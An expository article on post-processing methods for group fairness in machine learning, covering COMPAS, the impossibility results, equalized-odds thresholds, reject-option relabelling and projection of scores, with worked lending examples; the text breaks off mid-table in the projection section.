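# Post-Processing for Fairness: Projecting Predictions onto Constraints and Correcting Errors Across Subgroups

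## Group fairness criteria and the choice to correct a finished model

Post-processing for fairness is a family of machine learning techniques that change a trained model's predictions about people to meet some standard of fair treatment across groups, without changing the model itself. Lenders use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay, courts use them to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to predict who has a disease. The models learn from records of past cases, and their mistakes often affect one group more than another.

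COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American criminal justice, brought the subject to public notice. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether those defendants reoffended. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races because about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct, and the relationship between the criteria they used explains how this was possible.

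### Scores, thresholds and four criteria

The base model is the trained model whose outputs someone wants to correct. It takes in a person's recorded features and returns a score S, the predicted probability that the outcome Y is positive (Y = 1). "Positive" means that the predicted event happens, whether that event is repaying a loan or committing a crime, so a false positive can help or harm the person. The decision Ŷ is 1 if S is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Each person also belongs to a group G, such as a race or a sex. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, P(Y = 1 | G).

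Removing the group column from the data does little to make a model fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to redundant encodings, meaning that other features usually predict group membership well enough for a model to use it anyway. Group fairness criteria therefore compare the model's outputs across groups, regardless of which inputs it used.

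Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. For two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because the outcome Y does not appear in this equation. A bank could satisfy it by lending to carefully chosen applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out the perfect predictor, which accepts exactly the people who will repay.

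Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares like with like. Among people who share the same true outcome, the chance of a positive decision must not depend on the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

For y = 1, this equates the groups' true positive rates, the shares of truly positive people whom the rule accepts. For y = 0, it equates their false positive rates, the shares of truly negative people whom the rule accepts. Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 condition. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, while the chances for people who would default may differ. A perfect predictor meets both criteria.

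Calibration concerns the score itself. Among people given score v, a share v should have the positive outcome, and for calibration within groups this must hold in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = v, G = a) = v, for every score v and every group a.

If scores are calibrated within each group, a score of 0.8 means the same probability of a positive outcome in every group. Otherwise, a loan officer who knew applicants' groups would have a reason to interpret identical scores differently. Northpointe defended COMPAS using predictive parity, a coarser criterion related to calibration. It requires the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), to be equal across groups, so that the same share of people above the threshold are truly positive in each group.

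Equalized odds and calibration are both defined in terms of the recorded outcome Y, which is a weakness because that record can be biased. Oneto and Chiappa note that police patrol some neighbourhoods far more than others, so arrest records partly reflect where the police were. A model that predicted those records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, but its decisions would reproduce the bias in the records. Adjusting a model's outputs toward equalized odds or calibration cannot remove bias in Y.

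### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The base model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and is calibrated in both groups. In each group, 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, and 20% of those who score 0.2 would. The groups differ only in how many people get each score. The lender accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

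| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 (of whom would repay) | 500 (400) | 200 (160) |
| People with score 0.2 (of whom would repay) | 500 (100) | 800 (160) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The rule is equally accurate in both groups, and an accepted applicant is equally likely to repay in both. Yet a person who would repay has a 50% chance of getting a loan in group B and an 80% chance in group A, because more people in group B have low scores. In group B, 800 people score 0.2, and a fifth of them, 160 people, would repay. The lender rejects these 160 good borrowers and accepts the 160 who score 0.8. In group A, only 100 of the 500 good borrowers score 0.2.

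The false positive rates differ in the opposite direction. Group A's bad borrowers get loans more than three times as often as group B's. Someone might conclude from the false positive rates alone that the lender was being careful with group B, or from the true positive rates alone that it was shutting the group out.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A cleverer model would not get rid of this pattern unless it were perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any decision rule in any group. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates. Then

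FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.059, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the middle factor is the same and the first differs, so FPR and TPR cannot both match. Likewise, if FPR and TPR both match, the PPVs differ. If a better model gave group B the same TPR and FPR as group A, 0.80 and 0.20, only about 65% of the accepted people in group B would repay, against 80% in group A, because group B's base rate is 32%. A useful rule can equalize all three quantities only if the base rates are equal or the PPV is 1, which means that nobody is accepted wrongly.

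Chouldechova then examined COMPAS using ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants. Among the black defendants, 51% reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Predictive parity held, at least roughly, at cut-offs of 4 and higher on the tool's ten-point scale. Because the reoffending rates differed, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable at those cut-offs, and changing the cut-off could not have removed it.

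In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result about scores, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class. Balance for a class means that people with that outcome receive the same average score in each group. In the lending example, good borrowers average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and bad borrowers average 0.32 and 0.24, so both balance conditions fail. They showed that all three conditions can hold together only if the features allow perfect prediction or the base rates are equal.

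A few lines of algebra show the reason. Let y be the average score of the positives in a group and x that of the negatives. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

If balance holds, x and y are the same in both groups, so the left side is the same and p must be too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which makes the division impossible. In that case every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1, so prediction is perfect. The theorem holds however the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. They also proved that when the three conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions.

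Demographic parity fares no better. As *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts, later work showed that every pair drawn from demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration is incompatible when base rates differ. (Such results also need the score to carry some information about the outcome, and to fall short of certainty.)

Researchers disagree about how much room this leaves in practice. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) points out that the theorems place both requirements on the same output. If calibration applies to the score and equal error rates apply to the decision made from it, the two can coexist. This is possible when some decision rule with equal error rates has, in each group, a positive predictive value at or above the cut-off and a share of true negatives among the rejected that exceeds one minus the cut-off. The two groups above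 meet these conditions at a cut-off of 0.5, and on COMPAS, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar removed the error disparities while keeping the scores calibrated. However, the positive predictive values of the decisions then differ between groups, as the identity implies, and the new scores generally have to leave out some of the model's information.

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can satisfy criteria that conflict when applied exactly, provided small gaps are tolerated. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that calibration is hard to reconcile even with the much looser requirement that a weighted sum of the error rates match across groups. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because allowing gaps of a few percentage points is a different kind of relaxation from requiring an exact match on a weighted sum. *Revisiting Fairness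 Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that behaviour is fixed, and shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together when people respond to the rule. The criteria still conflict for a lender with a fixed population, a wide gap in base rates and an imperfect model.

### Where to intervene

Someone who has chosen a fairness criterion can apply it at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a penalty or constraint for unfairness to the training objective. Post-processing computes new outputs from those of the trained model. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the corrected decision depends only on the score, the person's group and perhaps a random draw. Designing the correction requires a sample of people with known scores,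 groups and outcomes, but not access to the model's internals.

Post-processing methods are less common than in-processing methods. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that counted 341 fairness methods, of which more than 200 were in-processing and 56 were post-processing.

Practitioners often have no choice but to correct a finished model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes the usual situation in production, where a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or a remote service returns predictions without showing how it made them. Commercial language models are a recent example. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, point out that many of the most capable ones provide only their output text and, at best, the probabilities of the words in it. Fairness methods that need a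 model's weights or internal representations cannot be used on them.

Even with full access, retraining takes time and money. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, timed several methods on American census data and found that one widely used in-processing algorithm took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model it was built on. Training must also be repeated for each criterion and each permitted gap. A team that wants to see what happens when false positive rates may differ by 5%, 10% or 15% cannot reuse the computations for one setting in the next, as Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*. A single score that different users correct in different ways avoids this repetition. Much of the literature seems to me to give this advantage too little weight, given that the criteria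 conflict and an institution might readily change its mind about them.

However, most post-processing methods require each person's group membership at the time of decision. An institution may not have recorded this information, and the law sometimes forbids using it.

### Equalising between groups or correcting within them

The methods differ in which faults they correct. Some equalise a quantity between groups, such as the acceptance rate or the true positive rate. The lender's rule does not equalise acceptance rates, since it accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The scores are already right on average, so closing the gap means refusing some people in group A who have an 80% chance of repaying, or accepting some in group B who have a 20% chance. Projection methods minimise the change needed to close the gap.

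The other aim is to make predictions correct within each subgroup, and by that standard the lender's scores need no correction if the only subgroups considered are A and B. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) suggests that this is common: under fairly general conditions, a model trained only to predict well is close to calibrated within each group. But the scores may still be wrong for smaller subgroups. Suppose that the 800 people in group B with score 0.2 include 100 recent immigrants with short credit histories, 60 of whom would repay. If 100 of the other 700 would also repay, the overall share is still 20% and group B still looks calibrated, but the score understates the immigrants' repayment rate by 40 percentage points.

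*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) addresses faults of this kind by extending calibration from a few named groups to a large collection of overlapping subgroups, a requirement called multicalibration. Its weaker form, multiaccuracy, requires only that predictions be right on average in each subgroup. Raising the immigrants' score to 0.6 would bring them above the threshold, increasing the lender's accuracy in group B from 80% to 82% and the acceptance rate there from 20% to 30%. This would narrow the gap with group A, but only by accident. If the hidden subgroup's scores had been too high instead, the same sort of correction would have widened the gap.

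The aims can also be pursued in sequence. Globus-Harris and colleagues advise against training a model to equalise errors, even when equal errors are the final goal. They recommend first calibrating the score in every group and then imposing the constraint, because building the constraint into the score destroys information needed to loosen it later.

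## Separate thresholds and randomised decisions for each group

The most direct way to close a gap between groups is to give each group its own threshold. If the scores vary finely enough, separate thresholds can equalise the groups' acceptance rates or their true positive rates. Equalized odds is harder to reach because it requires both true and false positive rates to match across groups, and lowering a threshold raises both. Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by deciding some cases at random.

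### The error rates each group can reach

The method starts from a plot for each group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the rule accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. The better the score separates good borrowers from bad ones, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where prediction is perfect.

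The lender in the worked example has only two scores, so each group has three points. They are (0, 0), (0.20, 0.80) and (1, 1) for group A, and (0, 0), (0.059, 0.50) and (1, 1) for group B. Using thresholds, the lender can put both groups at the same point only by rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.

If the lender chooses randomly between two thresholds, the resulting error rates are a weighted average of the two thresholds' rates, so they lie on the straight line between the points for those thresholds. By mixing thresholds this way, the lender can reach any point between the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance, and the outer edge formed by these lines.

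Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, so that point must lie in both groups' regions. At each false positive rate, the group with the lower edge limits the true positive rate. In the example, group A's edge starts as the line TPR = 4 × FPR, and group B's edge, after its middle point, is TPR = (15 + 17 × FPR) / 32. The two edges cross at a false positive rate of 5/37 (about 0.14) and a true positive rate of 20/37 (about 0.54). Group A sets the limit to the left of that point, and group B sets it to the right.

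### Choosing the best common point

Finding the best point in the overlap is a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. With two groups and two possible model outputs, there are four unknowns. Write a_H and a_L for the probabilities of accepting someone in group A with the high or the low score, and b_H and b_L for the same probabilities in group B. Accepting a good borrower adds one correct decision and accepting a bad one removes one, so the lender maximises

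300a_H − 300a_L + 120b_H − 480b_L,

where the first coefficient is group A's 400 good high scorers minus its 100 bad ones. The constraints are

0.8a_H + 0.2a_L = 0.5b_H + 0.5b_L (equal true positive rates),

0.2a_H + 0.8a_L = (1/17)b_H + (16/17)b_L (equal false positive rates),

with every probability between 0 and 1. The solution is a_H = 25/37, a_L = 0, b_H = 1 and b_L = 3/37. The table compares it with the best rules under the other criteria.

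| Rule | A, score 0.8 | A, score 0.2 | B, score 0.8 | B, score 0.2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 62.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Equalized odds | 67.6% | 0% | 100% | 8.1% | 73.2% |
| Demographic parity at a 20% rate | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Demographic parity at a 50% rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 37.5% | 71% |

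Under equalized odds, about 130 good borrowers in group A lose their loans and about 13 in group B gain one. The lender also makes about 160 bad loans instead of 140. Of the people it accepts, 80% would repay in group A and 65% in group B, so predictive parity no longer holds, as Chouldechova's identity implies.

Demographic parity gives the same accuracy at any common acceptance rate from 20% to 50%. Raising the rate by one percentage point accepts ten more high scorers in group A, which adds six correct decisions on average, and ten more low scorers in group B, which removes six.

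With finer scores, fewer people face a random decision, and each group needs at most two thresholds. The lender accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and draws lots only for people in between. Equal opportunity needs no lottery when the ROC curves are continuous, because the lender can move each group's threshold until the true positive rates match. The example needs one only because half of group A has exactly the same high score.

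The method needs little data about individuals. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, it needs only the eight joint frequencies of decision, group and outcome. It assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group; multicalibration handles overlapping groups.

### How close the result is to the best fair rule

Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a finished score loses nothing compared with training the model to be fair, provided the score is Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal score equals the true probability of the outcome given all the information the model is allowed to use.

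The argument begins with any rule that satisfies equalized odds, however it uses the features. A new rule gives each applicant the decision that the original rule makes for a randomly chosen person with the same group and Bayes-optimal score. The score contains everything the features reveal about the outcome, so each group's error rates stay the same. The new rule performs as well as the original, though it uses only score and group. The best equalized-odds rule that uses only score and group is therefore as good as the best one that uses all the features.

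Real scores are only approximations, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using one. Let d be the largest gap, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, between the share of people whom the actual score puts above the threshold and the share whom the Bayes-optimal score puts there. If the cost of a mistake is at most 1, then

expected loss of the corrected rule ≤ expected loss of the best equalized-odds rule + 2√2 × d.

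A gap of 0.02 thus adds at most about 0.057 to the expected loss. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. In practice nobody knows the Bayes-optimal score, so a lender cannot compute d. The bound is also only relative to other fair rules, all of which may be much less accurate than the original model. When the score is far from Bayes-optimal, the corrected rule can also be far from the best fair rule.

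### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, for Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people whose chance of avoiding default is at least 82%, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. Accepting a defaulter costs this lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would not have defaulted.

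| Criterion | What it equalises | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Acceptance among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Acceptance among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance overall | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost no profit, but under it, among people who would not default, black people qualify for loans much less often than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity closes that gap but costs 7.2% of the profit. Equalized odds costs 19.8% because the scores predict default best for white borrowers, and the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

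Hardt and colleagues see this cost as a useful incentive, since a lender that wants the profit back has to get better at predicting repayment in the groups it currently predicts badly. They chose to use default on any account because it makes the differences between criteria easier to see. Such defaults are far more common than default on a particular new loan (18% against about 2% at the cut-off), so the percentages do not estimate what a real lender would lose.

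Hardt and colleagues also showed that you cannot tell from the error rates why a score violates equalized odds. One score might use the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only through its link to ethnicity. Another might use wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs between groups. They constructed two such cases in which group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution. The correction is therefore the same in both, although it removes profiling in the first and amounts to a form of affirmative action in the second.

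### Relabelling people near the threshold

An older method, proposed by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang in 2012, changes decisions near the threshold without randomising them. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) developed the reasoning behind it in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*. They imagine a decision-maker who judges each applicant on merit and then, perhaps unconsciously, slightly raises the scores of people in the favoured group and slightly lowers those of people in the deprived group. This bias changes the outcome only for applicants near the threshold. A model trained on such decisions learns the bias, so its output is least trustworthy there.

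The correction overrides the model's decision when the score is between 0.5 − η and 0.5 + η, where η is a chosen margin. In that band, everyone in the deprived group gets the positive decision and everyone in the favoured group gets the negative one. In effect, the deprived group has a threshold of 0.5 − η and the favoured group a threshold of 0.5 + η. Kamiran and colleagues also describe a version that uses several models and overrides the decision wherever they disagree.

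The method fails when scores take only a few distinct values. In the lending example, any margin below 0.3 changes nothing, and a margin of 0.3 or more rejects everyone in group A and accepts everyone in group B. The bias model also does not fit the example well, because it describes records of somebody's past decisions, such as university admissions, whereas repayment is the borrower's own action.

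Kamiran and colleagues separate the part of a gap that legitimate factors explain from the part they call illegal. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men apply to medicine, which admits 20% of applicants of either sex, while everyone else applies to courses that admit 60%. Then 48% of men and 32% of women get in, and the choice of course explains the whole 16-point gap. In their experiments, relabelling mainly removed the unexplained part.

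The method is widely available in software, including the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360. By default, the toolkit's *RejectOptionClassification* tries 100 thresholds and 50 margins and looks for a difference in acceptance rates between groups of at most five percentage points. Such a search checks the final decisions, which matters because *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* found that the relabelling method became much fairer when parity was enforced in the decisions rather than in the model's estimated probabilities.

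### Keeping the scores calibrated

Hardt and colleagues' correction outputs a decision. But if a judge or doctor will read the score instead, it should stay calibrated in each group. *On Fairness and Calibration* describes how to equalise one error rate across groups while keeping the score calibrated. The paper defines the false positive rate as the average score of people with a negative outcome, and the false negative rate as one minus the average score of people with a positive outcome.

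As in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, calibration and the group's base rate together fix the ratio between these two rates. Every calibrated score for the group therefore lies on one line, which runs from perfect prediction to a score that gives everybody the base rate. Raising the better-predicted group's error rate to match the other group's, while keeping its score calibrated, means moving along this line to a less informative score.

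The algorithm moves them by withholding scores at random. With probability α, a person in the better-predicted group gets the group's base rate instead of their own score. The scores remain calibrated, because the people who lose theirs are a random sample of the group. The required probability is

α = (g₁ − g₂) / (g₀ − g₂),

where g₁ is the error rate of the worse-predicted group, g₂ that of the better-predicted group, and g₀ what the latter would be if everyone in that group got the base rate. If α comes out above 1, no solution exists.

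In the lending example, the false negative rate is 0.32 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Giving everyone in group A the base rate of 0.5 as their score would raise that group's false negative rate to exactly 0.50, so equalising the rates requires α = 1. The lender would have to discard every score in group A and could not tell good applicants there from bad ones. Equalising the false positive rates instead would mean discarding every score in group B.

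Results on real data were mixed. On census data, the algorithm equalised false negative rates between men and women when predicting income, but widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart disease data, the aim was to equalise a weighted sum of both errors between middle-aged and older patients. These groups were nearly equal already, so the correction added little error. On COMPAS, equalising false positive rates was impossible because it would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate. The algorithm has the lowest error of any method that meets both conditions, so a better algorithm could not have avoided these problems.

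### Several outcomes, and equal meaning for decisions

*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extends the linear programme to models that choose among more than two outcomes. For each group, the programme solves for a table of probabilities that the corrected rule outputs class i when the base model outputs class j. The strictest criterion requires each kind of mistake to occur at the same rate in every group. This would matter for a model that predicts when someone will reoffend, since mistaking one year for three is worse than mistaking two years for three. A looser criterion equalises only the rate of correct predictions for each class across groups.

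The corrected rule has to draw its output at random using the probabilities in the table, because always choosing the most probable class can reproduce the base model's predictions and their unfairness.

Putzel and Lee ran 936 corrections on 117 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 people and three outcomes. When they minimised the overall number of errors, 30% of the solutions stopped predicting at least one outcome. Giving rare combinations of group and outcome more weight reduced this to 0.2%, but also lowered overall accuracy somewhat. Three groups were harder to equalise than two, and the method worked best when the dataset was large relative to the number of groups and classes.

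*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves a different problem, that of satisfying sufficiency. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires predictive parity and also requires that the share of rejected people who are truly positive be the same in every group. The lender's original rule meets both conditions, but only because there are two scores. If accepted applicants could score either 0.9 or 0.6, and a larger share of one group's accepted applicants scored 0.9, that group's accepted applicants would repay more often, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

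Benger and Ligett use the same geometric approach as Hardt and colleagues, with the shares of positives among accepted and rejected people as the axes. For a given acceptance rate, the lender does best in each group by accepting people in descending order of score, with a lottery at the last score if necessary. Mixing this rule with a lottery that ignores scores brings both shares closer to the group's base rate. Together, these rules produce the group's whole region of possible pairs of shares. The best fair rule lies on the edge of the area where the groups' regions overlap. That point is usually inside at least one group's region, where no threshold rule can produce it, so people in that group face a lottery.

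Accuracy fell only slightly in their tests. It went from 88.2% to 86.8% on credit scores for black and white borrowers, and from 81.9% to 81.7% when they predicted income in California and equalised between men and women. Under the unconstrained credit rule, 20% of rejected white applicants and 13% of rejected black applicants would have repaid. Under the fair rule, the figure was 23% for both, so the groups became equal partly because rejections became less accurate in each. With many groups, the regions may not overlap at all, and then no rule of this kind exists.

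### Lotteries between people with the same score

In the equalized-odds solution for the lending example, 500 people in group A have identical scores, but about 338 of them get loans and 162 do not, purely by chance. About 65 people in group B get loans although each has only a 20% chance of repaying. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, collected the objections to such lotteries. Lotteries waste information that the decision-maker already has, and their errors fall on the unlucky rather than on the people whose cases are most uncertain. If a method equalises errors only by randomising decisions in the better-predicted group, it also harms that group without helping the other. This last objection applies fully to withholding scores, but less to equalized odds, which gives good borrowers in group B a slightly better chance of a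 loan than before.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, found another problem in the credit data. Everyone in a group who scores between the two thresholds has the same chance of a loan, however much their scores differ. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 (on a rescaled range) both had a 50% chance, though the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, though only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, whereas white applicants between the thresholds all had 50%.

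Their remedy replaces the flat probability between the thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. On the credit data, this changed accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points, and equalized odds still held almost exactly. Depending on the curve, the applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25. But two people with the same score can still get different results, and when half a group shares one score, as in the lending example, a smoother curve makes no difference.

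Whether that remaining difference is unfair depends on what equal treatment means. Small and colleagues use a common definition of individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. A lottery that gives two people the same odds satisfies this definition, but a plain threshold violates it by separating people whose scores are almost identical. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) therefore uses randomised rules to achieve individual fairness. Someone who thinks equal people should get equal results, not just equal chances, will still object.

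*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries outright. It follows the philosopher John Broome, for whom fairness concerns the claims people have on a good. If two patients have equal claims on one kidney, giving it to either without a draw overrides the other's claim, whereas a draw at least gives each a chance. If one patient's claim is slightly stronger, that patient should get a somewhat better chance, because it would be odd for the other to go from an equal chance to none. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain and that many institutions use the same ones. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, so a person whom its model underrates may be turned down by all of them. Lotteries would spread such mistakes across different people.

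This defence does not carry over easily to equalized odds. Broome's lottery gives every claimant some chance, and a better one to those with stronger claims. If the probability of repaying measures the strength of a claim, the lottery in the example violates this. Low scorers have no chance of a loan in group A and an 8% chance in group B, while high scorers have a 68% chance in group A and are certain to get a loan in group B. These chances balance the groups' error rates and do not follow individual claims. Jain and colleagues' argument is also about scarce goods, and a lender with enough money for every good borrower does not have to ration loans.

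It is more practical to learn more about the people who are hard to classify. Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose allocating a fixed budget of questions or tests unevenly, much as a doctor orders further tests only when a diagnosis is unclear. Their system can collect more features for one group than another, or keep collecting them for each person until the predicted probability is high or low enough to decide. On four public datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, it could equalise errors without randomising decisions, and it often had substantially lower error rates than randomised methods with the same budget. *On Fairness and Calibration* likewise concludes that the most meaningful improvement for COMPAS would be better data or features for black defendants. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) adds theoretical support by showing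 that more information always improves the selection rule when predictions are calibrated in each group.

Hardt and colleagues advise using their correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option. If the lender could identify the underrated recent immigrants among group B's low scorers, the best equalized-odds rule would be 77.6% accurate instead of 73.2%, and the chance of a high scorer in group A losing the draw would fall from 32% to 11%.

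## Projecting predicted probabilities onto a fairness constraint

Most of the methods so far turn a score into a fair decision. Projection methods instead return a new set of scores. They look for the scores closest to the base model's that satisfy a fairness constraint. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, trace the idea to the mathematician Imre Csiszár, who in 1975 studied how to find the member of a set of probability distributions closest to a given one. They call this information projection, and their algorithm for classifiers is FairProjection.

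### Closeness between two sets of scores

Suppose the base model gives a person with features x a probability p_c(x) for each possible outcome c. A loan has two outcomes, and an exam might have five grades. The task is to choose new probabilities h_c(x), which must also add up to 1 for each person.

The constraints have to be linear in the new probabilities, so they can only limit weighted averages of them. In this form, demographic parity requires the groups to have the same mean probability. Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same mean among people with the same true outcome, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions.

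An f-divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved. For one person it is

D_f = Σ_c p_c · f(h_c / p_c) − f(1),

where f is a convex function, and the method minimises the average of D_f over everyone. If the probabilities do not change, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Two choices of f matter here:

- f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_c h_c log(h_c / p_c).
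- f(t) = −log t gives Σ_c p_c log(p_c / h_c), the same formula with the two sets of probabilities swapped. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ_c p_c log h_c, because the two differ by an amount that does not depend on h.

Both depend on ratios, so a change of a given size increases them more when the score is near 0 or 1. The KL divergence is 0.020 when a score is lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.037 when it is lowered from 0.2 to 0.1.

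### Why the solution multiplies each probability by a factor

Write the constraints as E[G(x)h(x)] ≤ 0, where E is the average over people and G(x) is a matrix with one row for each constraint and one column for each outcome. The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price λ_k ≥ 0 on breaking constraint k and adds the total charge to the divergence. With KL divergence, the quantity to minimise is the average over people of

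Σ_c h_c log(h_c / p_c) + Σ_k λ_k Σ_c G_kc(x) h_c.

Once the prices are fixed, nothing links one person's probabilities to another's, so each person is a separate small problem. A further multiplier μ keeps that person's probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to h_c to zero gives

log(h_c / p_c) + 1 + Σ_k λ_k G_kc(x) + μ = 0.

Let v_c(x) = −Σ_k λ_k G_kc(x). Then h_c equals p_c times e^(v_c), times a constant that is the same for all of this person's outcomes. The constant must make the probabilities add up to 1, so

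h_c = p_c e^(v_c) / Σ_j p_j e^(v_j).

This is the tilting formula. Other f-divergences give a solution of the same form, h_c = p_c · φ(v_c + γ), where φ is the inverse of the derivative of f and γ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies p_c by a factor, any outcome with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero.

To find the multipliers λ, we substitute the tilted probabilities back into the problem. This gives the dual problem, which is to choose λ ≥ 0 to minimise the average over people of log Σ_c p_c e^(v_c). The dual has one unknown for each constraint, rather than one for every person and outcome. Once we have λ, we can also correct the scores of new people by applying the formula for the tilted probabilities.

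### The lending example

In the lending example, groups A and B are the same size, so their mean scores are equal when all the scores, with those in B negated, average to zero. This equality is a pair of opposite inequalities, whose two Lagrange multipliers combine into a single number λ that can be positive or negative. The tilting formula multiplies the odds of repayment, h / (1 − h), by e^(−λ) for everyone in A and by e^λ for everyone in B, so log-odds fall by λ in A and rise by λ in B.

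The slope of the dual objective is half of B's mean score minus half of A's. At λ = 0 it is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, so raising λ lowers the objective. At λ = 0.536 the slope is zero and the two means match. The odds for A's high scorers have then dropped from 4 to 2.34, which corresponds to a score of 0.70.

| Scores | A, high | A, low | B, high | B, low | Mean in A | Mean in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
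| Base model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Equal means, KL divergence | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Equal means, cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Equal means for each outcome, KL divergence | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.429 | 0.375 |

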